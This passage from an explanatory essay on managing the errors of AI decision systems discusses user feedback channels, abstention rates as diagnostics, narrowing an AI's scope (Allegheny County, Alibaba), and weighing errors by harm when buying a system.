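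Such repairs help only future cases, and frontline users need a way to reach someone who can make them. The county's software had a field for feedback, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they rarely got a useful reply. The county had also told them little about how the score worked, to keep them from manipulating it. *CHAP* suggests that abstention rates can point to problems without anyone filling in a form, because an agent that abstains unusually often on some kind of task may lack a tool or have unclear instructions.

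An organization can also narrow the AI's use. Alibaba gave its agent only standardized requests, which made up less than 10% of chats. Allegheny County's software gave no score to 7.5% of reports because it had too little information about them, and the investigators who visit families never see the score. Narrowing works best when the people who handle the excluded cases are at least as accurate on them as the AI would be.

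Finally, knowing about a system's errors can affect whether to buy it. According to Grimon and Mills, some American states have held back from using algorithms in child protection because of concerns about bias. It can also affect which of two systems to buy. Suppose a hospital can buy the AI from the 1,000-case example, which makes 40 errors on ordinary cases and 80 in the failure region, or a rival that makes 80 on ordinary cases and 50 in the failure region. The first makes fewer errors in total (120 against 130). But if an error in the failure region does five times as much harm, the first AI's errors do as much harm as 440 ordinary errors and the rival's as much as 330, so the hospital should buy the rival.
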